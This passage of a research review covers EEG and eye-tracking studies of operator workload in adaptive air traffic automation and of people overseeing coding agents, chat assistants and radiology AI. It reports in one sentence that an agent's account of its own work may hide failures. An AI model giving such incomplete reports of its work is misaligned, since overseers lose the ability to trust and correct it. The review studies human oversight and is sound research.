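The Toulouse display hid some aircraft when the workload index was high. Looking at a full display tends to suppress alpha power, so an emptier one may raise alpha and lower the index directly, without freeing the trainee to think about the remaining traffic. In the Munich simulation, reduced automation made controllers use the mouse and move their eyes in new ways. The classifier was trained on a calibration run under full automation, and it may have responded to these movements themselves. In both studies, the index may also have reflected a real change in load or vigilance. Even a highly significant difference in the index isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

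A drop in the index just after the aid switches on can also mislead researchers. Aricò and colleagues show a recording of one trainee in which the index drops after each activation. The system switches on when a reading is unusually high, and some high readings are partly due to chance, so the next reading will tend to be lower even without help. If a trainee's average is 0.40 and readings half a minute apart correlate at 0.5, a reading of 0.60 will on average be followed by one of 0.50. Comparing whole scenarios with and without the aid avoids this error, because high readings fall back in both.

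An independent test should therefore use a measure that the loop does not use and the aid does not directly change. Suitable measures would be the conflicts the trainees miss and how the supervisors respond to an unexpected failure.

### Switching at a bad moment

An adaptive system may change the task when the operator is least able to cope. Di Flumeri and colleagues reduced the automation after a period of low vigilance, so a controller who had lost track of the traffic received a larger sector and had to start giving commands. In their scenarios, the remaining automation and the highlights gave some protection. With less support, reducing the automation could cause the sudden takeover it was meant to prevent.

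Hinss and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded more slowly after switching tasks, whether or not they had chosen to switch. In one experiment they cite, people made almost 30 percent fewer errors when a cue announced the switch, though the researchers did not report a statistical test. A control room system could therefore warn the controller twenty seconds before returning a task and show which aircraft will need attention. It could also wait until the controller has finished the current command.

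Adaptive displays are also less predictable. A trainee might see one collision alert blink and, five minutes later, see another appear as a shrinking box only because his EEG had changed. If he has not understood the rule, he may think the second alert means something different. Half of the controllers who tested the Red Alert flash had not understood it, and they detected far fewer alerts than the others.

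Hidden changes in who is flying are more dangerous. MIT News reports that feedback on Air-Guardian included a suggestion to add an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the guardian takes control. Without one, a pilot might correct a movement the guardian had made, or assume the guardian was still flying after it had handed control back. Hinss and colleagues advise designers to show at all times whether an adaptation is active, and describe recommendations that operators should always be able to switch it off.

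If overload is rare, most activations will be false, as the earlier calculation for control rooms showed. An unnecessary blue highlight does little harm, but unnecessarily hiding traffic or handing over an aircraft could cause a mistake. Each adaptation also reveals the system's assessment of the operator, and a controller who feels alert may stop trusting a system that keeps treating him as inattentive. Hinss and colleagues found little research on how this affects trust in adaptive interfaces.

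Better performance can also come with worse awareness. Hinss and colleagues cite an experiment in which automatically proposed routes improved operators' results but worsened their grasp of the situation. A closed loop that optimises response times could have the same effect without anybody noticing until the automation failed.

### Letting the operator choose

Adaptable automation lets operators switch an aid on or off themselves. This avoids sensors and false activations, and operators know why the display has changed. But they must realise that they need help, which a drowsy or absorbed person may not. Hinss and colleagues prefer adaptive systems for this reason. Bailey and colleagues add that people often keep manual control even when they could automate a task.

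Bailey and colleagues tested operator-chosen automation in a second experiment with the same tasks. Half the participants could press a button that automated the steering for ten seconds. The others received the same periods of automation but had no control over them. Participants with the button managed resources less well and reported higher workload than the others. Those who pressed it more often also steered less accurately.

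Each press gave only ten seconds of relief, so a full minute took six presses. A controller who could automate a task for the next half hour would make far fewer decisions. People who were struggling may also have pressed the button more often, so poor steering may have caused the presses rather than the reverse. When Bailey and colleagues compared the button with the EEG-driven system from the first experiment, the only significant difference was that people with the button reported higher workload.

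James Christensen and Justin Estepp published a more direct comparison in 2013. People controlled several simulated aircraft on three days within a week. The same aids were switched on by the participants' physiological readings, by the participants themselves, or not at all. Performance did not differ significantly between the conditions on the first two days, but on the third day people performed best when their physiological readings controlled the aids. The researchers had designed the system so that it and the person using it could adapt to each other, which may take longer than the single session used in most of these experiments.

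In the scheme that Bailey and colleagues describe, a fully adaptive system lets both the operator and the computer start a change. The computer might offer to take over routine commands when a controller's load appears high, and act by itself only if the controller does not answer and a conflict is getting close. An offer is another thing for a busy controller to read, so it would have to be short and easy to ignore.

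## What do the measures show about people supervising AI systems?

A coding agent is an AI system that plans changes to a program, edits the files and runs the result by itself. Its supervisor also has to watch and step in when needed, but watches text and code instead of moving aircraft. Many versions of a program could be acceptable, so the supervisor often has no single right answer to compare the agent's work with. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add that agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and that an agent's report on its own work may hide failures.

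Most of the errors come with no warning. Software can calculate that two aircraft will pass too close and sound an alarm, but a faulty line of code looks like the lines around it and may pass every available test. However, the fault stays in the code, so a programmer can read it that evening or run it with awkward input to see if it breaks, whereas a controller who looks away for a minute may miss a conflict altogether. Catching errors in code therefore depends less on constant watching than on deciding to check and knowing what to check for.

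Eye tracking is harder to use when the person supervising an AI system is reading code. Lines of code are often only about 5 millimetres apart on the screen, which is less than a tracker's typical error, and they move whenever the person scrolls. A researcher can usually tell that somebody was reading the code, but not which line.

### A coding agent and a chat assistant

*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues at Oregon State University, 2026) tested two beliefs about "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and let AI write the code. The beliefs are that people stay invested in a project even when they no longer write its code, and that delegating more work lowers their cognitive load.

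Eleven students each did two 20-minute sessions. In one they used Cursor, an agent that edited the files itself. In the other they used GitHub Copilot Chat, a chat assistant that answered questions and proposed changes they could apply. Five students used the agent on a project of their own and the chat assistant on an unfamiliar web application, and the other six did the reverse.

The students wore a headset with ten dry electrodes. For each two-second window, the researchers calculated a theta/alpha ratio, I, from frontal theta and alpha at Pz. They compared it with the median ratio during two minutes of rest with eyes open:

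load = ln(I / I_rest).

A load of 0 means the ratio is at its resting level, and a load of 0.94 means it is e^0.94, or about 2.6, times that level. This does not mean 2.6 times the mental effort, because nobody knows how the ratio scales with effort.

| Project | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 0.67, or 2.0 times rest (six people) | 0.94, or 2.6 times rest (three people) |
| Unfamiliar code | 0.25, or 1.3 times rest (five people) | 0.49, or 1.6 times rest (six people) |

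On both kinds of project, the median ratio was about 30 percent higher with the agent. The gap was widest while students wrote prompts (0.81 against 0.39) and while they looked at the running program (0.74 against 0.45). It was small while they read the AI's output. Schutz and colleagues suggest that the burden of working with an agent comes mainly from stating what you want and checking the result.

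That is plausible, but the EEG evidence for it is limited. The highest figure comes from only three people, because the electrodes recorded no usable signal in two of the five sessions with the agent on students' own projects. Each row of the table also compares different people. For these reasons, the researchers describe the EEG differences without testing them statistically.

The six students who used the agent on unfamiliar code had a lower load with it (0.49) than with the chat assistant on their own project (0.67). In the other group, load was 0.25 with the chat assistant on unfamiliar code and 0.94 with the agent on their own project. If the effects of the tool and the project add up, the agent raised load by the average difference between the agent and the chat assistant in the two groups, (0.69 − 0.18) / 2, or about 0.26. By the same reasoning, working on one's own project raised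 load by about 0.44, so the choice of project seems to have mattered more than the choice of tool.

Load was higher with the agent in both rows. A lasting difference between the two groups cannot explain this, because it would have made load higher with the agent in one row and lower in the other. But with so few people, chance could easily explain the result.

The ratio may also have risen for reasons other than a heavier burden. It was higher on students' own projects, which they knew better, and Schutz and colleagues think the students put in more effort there because they cared more about the result. If so, a high ratio partly reflects involvement. What the students were looking at also affects the ratio, because visual attention lowers alpha, and the running programs differed between projects.

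The researchers also left idle time out of the analysis. If idle time includes waiting for the agent to finish, the medians describe students' load only while they were active. An agent that gave people long breaks between short bursts of hard work would look burdensome on this measure.

### Did the students lose interest?

Schutz and colleagues compared alpha power on the two sides of the forehead to measure students' investment in the work. Less alpha on the left than on the right is supposed to indicate a tendency to approach an activity, and the reverse a tendency to withdraw from it. When students worked on their own projects, the median asymmetry was near zero with the agent (−0.04) and leaned towards approach with the chat assistant (0.38). Strong asymmetries in either direction occurred in 5 percent of time windows with the agent and 21 percent with the chat assistant. The researchers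 call this loss of investment "interest atrophy".

These numbers support that conclusion only weakly. The −0.04 again comes from three people, and the two frontal electrodes sat closer to the midline than is usual for this measure. Most of the strong asymmetries came from the chat sessions on unfamiliar code, where they appeared in 35 percent of windows. Those sessions included the two students whose recordings with the agent failed. If the headset fitted these two badly in both sessions, poor contact at one frontal electrode could have produced some of the asymmetry.

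The screen recordings give much firmer results. Schutz and colleagues divided each session into cycles, each running from one prompt to the next. With the agent, students read code in 34 percent of cycles on the unfamiliar project and 29 percent on their own projects. With the chat assistant, they read code in 62 and 73 percent. The difference between the agent and the chat assistant was statistically significant when comparing each student's two sessions (p = 0.006). Students looked at the running program in 83 percent of cycles with the agent and 47 percent with the chat assistant.

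Reading less code is not necessarily careless, because pressing a button is a better way to check that it works than reading the code behind it. But pressing it will not reveal a security hole. The students' results did not differ significantly between the tools, though the groups were too small to show anything but a very large difference.

### Programming with and without AI

The Oregon State experiment cannot show whether using an agent is more or less tiring than programming without AI, because all the students used AI. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) included a condition without AI, but tested a chat assistant instead of an agent. Sixty students in Bari and Copenhagen each did two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. ChatGPT used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is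 far weaker than current coding agents.

The researchers recorded EEG and eye tracking for all the students. The 34 in Bari also wore a wristband that measured skin conductance and heart rate variability. Of ten physiological measures, two differed between the conditions. The theta/alpha ratio was lower with AI in the first task, and students blinked more with AI in the second. The researchers interpret both differences as signs of lower cognitive load, the blinking because visual demand tends to suppress it.

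The table shows the statistical model's estimates of the theta/alpha ratio in four situations, each relative to programming without AI in the study's first task.

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1.11 |
| Second | −1.03 | −0.87 |

Only the students who began without AI had a noticeably higher ratio. In the second task, AI made almost no difference. Perhaps starting an unfamiliar experiment is demanding, and ChatGPT made it easier. The figures don't support a general claim that AI lowers the ratio, because the average effect over both tasks is less than half the effect in the first task.

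The significant effects were small. The AI condition, task order and their combination together explained about 2 percent of the variation in the ratio. Fixation duration, the number of fixations, beta power, skin conductance and heart rate variability showed no significant difference. The results also did not differ significantly between undergraduate and graduate students.

The NASA-TLX results are hard to interpret. Students who rated the physical demand as high tended to write worse programs when they worked without AI, but not when they worked with it. None of the other five scales showed a significant difference of this kind. Typing Java for 20 minutes takes little physical effort, so students may have used that scale to report general discomfort.

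The findings of Burelli and colleagues and of Schutz and colleagues are compatible, because load could fall when a programmer gets a chat assistant and rise again when an agent replaces it. But nobody has shown this in the same people, and the two teams calculated the ratio from different electrodes.

### Missing faults in an agent's code

An overseer's load matters mostly because it might affect how many errors they miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured missed errors directly. In the study, 36 people wore eye-tracking glasses while using an agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two it had a fault that the supplied checks exposed, and in the other two it had a fault that passed those checks.

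People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the outcome was recorded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking supervisors how confident they were would therefore have been a poor way to find the missed faults.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did something beyond running the supplied checks, so few of these failures came from not checking at all. Often, though, what they did could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, people produced evidence that could expose the fault, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant.

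Eye movements did not reliably predict who would catch a fault. Overall, participants made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed a fault (147) than when they missed one (167). But the 16 people who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. The overall comparison mixed differences between people with differences between good and bad checking. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not distinguish fixed faults from missed ones either.

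These gaze measures describe how people's eyes moved over a whole task, not what they looked at. A fairer test of eye tracking would record whether people looked at the faulty line of code or at the test result that exposed it. The researchers would need large type or short programs to record this accurately.

Simpler measures did better. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing (62 percent against 43 percent), probably because they were reading and thinking. Some of the extra time went on repairing the fault, though, so the longer sessions don't only reflect more careful checking.

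Seeing a visible fault may make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with a visible fault, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because only six people were in the group that had the correct task in between.

### Radiologists and wrong AI advice

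Eye tracking is better suited to studying radiologists who check AI advice, because an X-ray does not scroll and a suspicious spot has a known position. Wrong advice can badly mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they thought was an AI's rating. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. The experiment had no gaze data, so it does not show whether those who accepted a wrong rating had examined the image.

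In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2025), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues tracked the gaze of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected tumours. The radiologists believed an AI had drawn the boxes, but the researchers had arranged them so that 80 percent of the tumours had a box and 80 percent of the healthy images had none.

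When a box correctly marked a tumour, the radiologists looked at the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer than without the box. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. The researchers describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly.

However, the radiologists always read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. Practice could have made the second reading quicker, which would make the boxes seem to encourage longer and wider searches. Practice would not explain why gaze reached the tumours sooner with the boxes.

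The main gaze analysis covers only correct boxes, but the accuracy figures also cover wrong and missing ones. On the 12 images where a tumour had no box and there was no false box, two of the radiologists did about as well or slightly better with the AI display on than with it off. The third found 2 of the tumours with the display on and 8 with it off. On 12 healthy images with a false box, the same radiologist was right about 2 with the display on and 7 with it off.

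This radiologist was also the quickest. On images with correct boxes, the median reading time was 5 seconds, compared with 13 and 15 for the others, and the gaze covered about half of the lungs. Hasty reading does not seem to explain the missed tumours, because on the images where the tumour had no box, the radiologist apparently took longer with the display on (about 12 seconds) than with it off (5 seconds). This assumes that the main results label the columns correctly, since the appendix prints them in the opposite order. Usable gaze data exist for only eight of these images.

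Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 mammography study by Gommers and colleagues. With AI support, readers in that study also looked longer at the areas containing tumours and were more accurate overall, but their gaze covered less of the breast. Searching less of the image saves time when the AI has marked everything important, but it makes readers less likely to find a tumour the AI has missed.

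Researchers can also measure how often people compare the AI's advice with the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted X-ray reading, counted gaze shifts between the AI's output and the X-ray and timed how long people looked at the X-ray. It concluded that explanations people can verify support this kind of checking. Gaze shifts are better evidence of checking than time spent looking at the AI's output, but someone can carefully compare the output with the X-ray and still accept a wrong answer.

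### Checking habits and three months of oversight

Interviews and work records cover longer periods and more ordinary conditions than most sensor studies. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly give an agent permission stop paying attention to what they approve.

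*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 statistics students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

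The tutors found the workload manageable but repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They could not see whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the period, the lecturer was not yet using it because they wanted to assess its quality first.

In week nine, the researchers changed the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback and added five features to the interface. Seven of the eight tutors valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review. They also liked a page for sharing interesting conversations with one another. But all except one rated the task as equally or less sociable than before, and they remained unsure whether their work mattered. They also rated the workload as slightly less tolerable, perhaps because the end of term was approaching.

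The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much each change helped. It suggests, however, that a designer who looked only for overload would have missed the main complaint. An EEG index might have shown that the tutors' engagement was low, but it could not have shown that they doubted whether anyone used their feedback.

### What evidence supports the claims about burden?

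The only physiological evidence that agents fail to lower cognitive load comes from the small group at Oregon State. The opposite claim, that vibe coding reduces mental effort, is based largely on developers' own reports, and Schutz and colleagues cite this reliance on self-reports as a reason for their study. Evidence of approval fatigue and of boredom when reviewing AI output also comes mainly from self-reports.

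Self-reports can be badly wrong about some things. Both coding studies cite an experiment in which experienced developers using early-2025 AI tools took 19 percent longer, while believing that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. This is a reason to measure speed directly, but a tutor's report that the work is boring is still credible, because boredom is a feeling and the tutor is best placed to report it.

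The evidence that people accept faulty AI work while feeling confident comes from comparing their final answers with the correct ones and from their own confidence ratings, so it does not depend on sensors. Self-reports are appropriate here because the researchers wanted to know how confident people felt.

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it. They cite an EEG study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain areas. But writing an essay with help differs from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during the task does not show that people lost a skill. A better test would measure how well people find faults without AI before and after several months of supervising agents.

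*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a way to estimate an overseer's cognitive load without measuring the person. For submarine crew who review AI-generated security alerts, the estimate would come from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby contacts. The system would show fewer low-value alerts when the estimated load was high. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and the paper presents the link between these data and poorer reviewing as a hypothesis.
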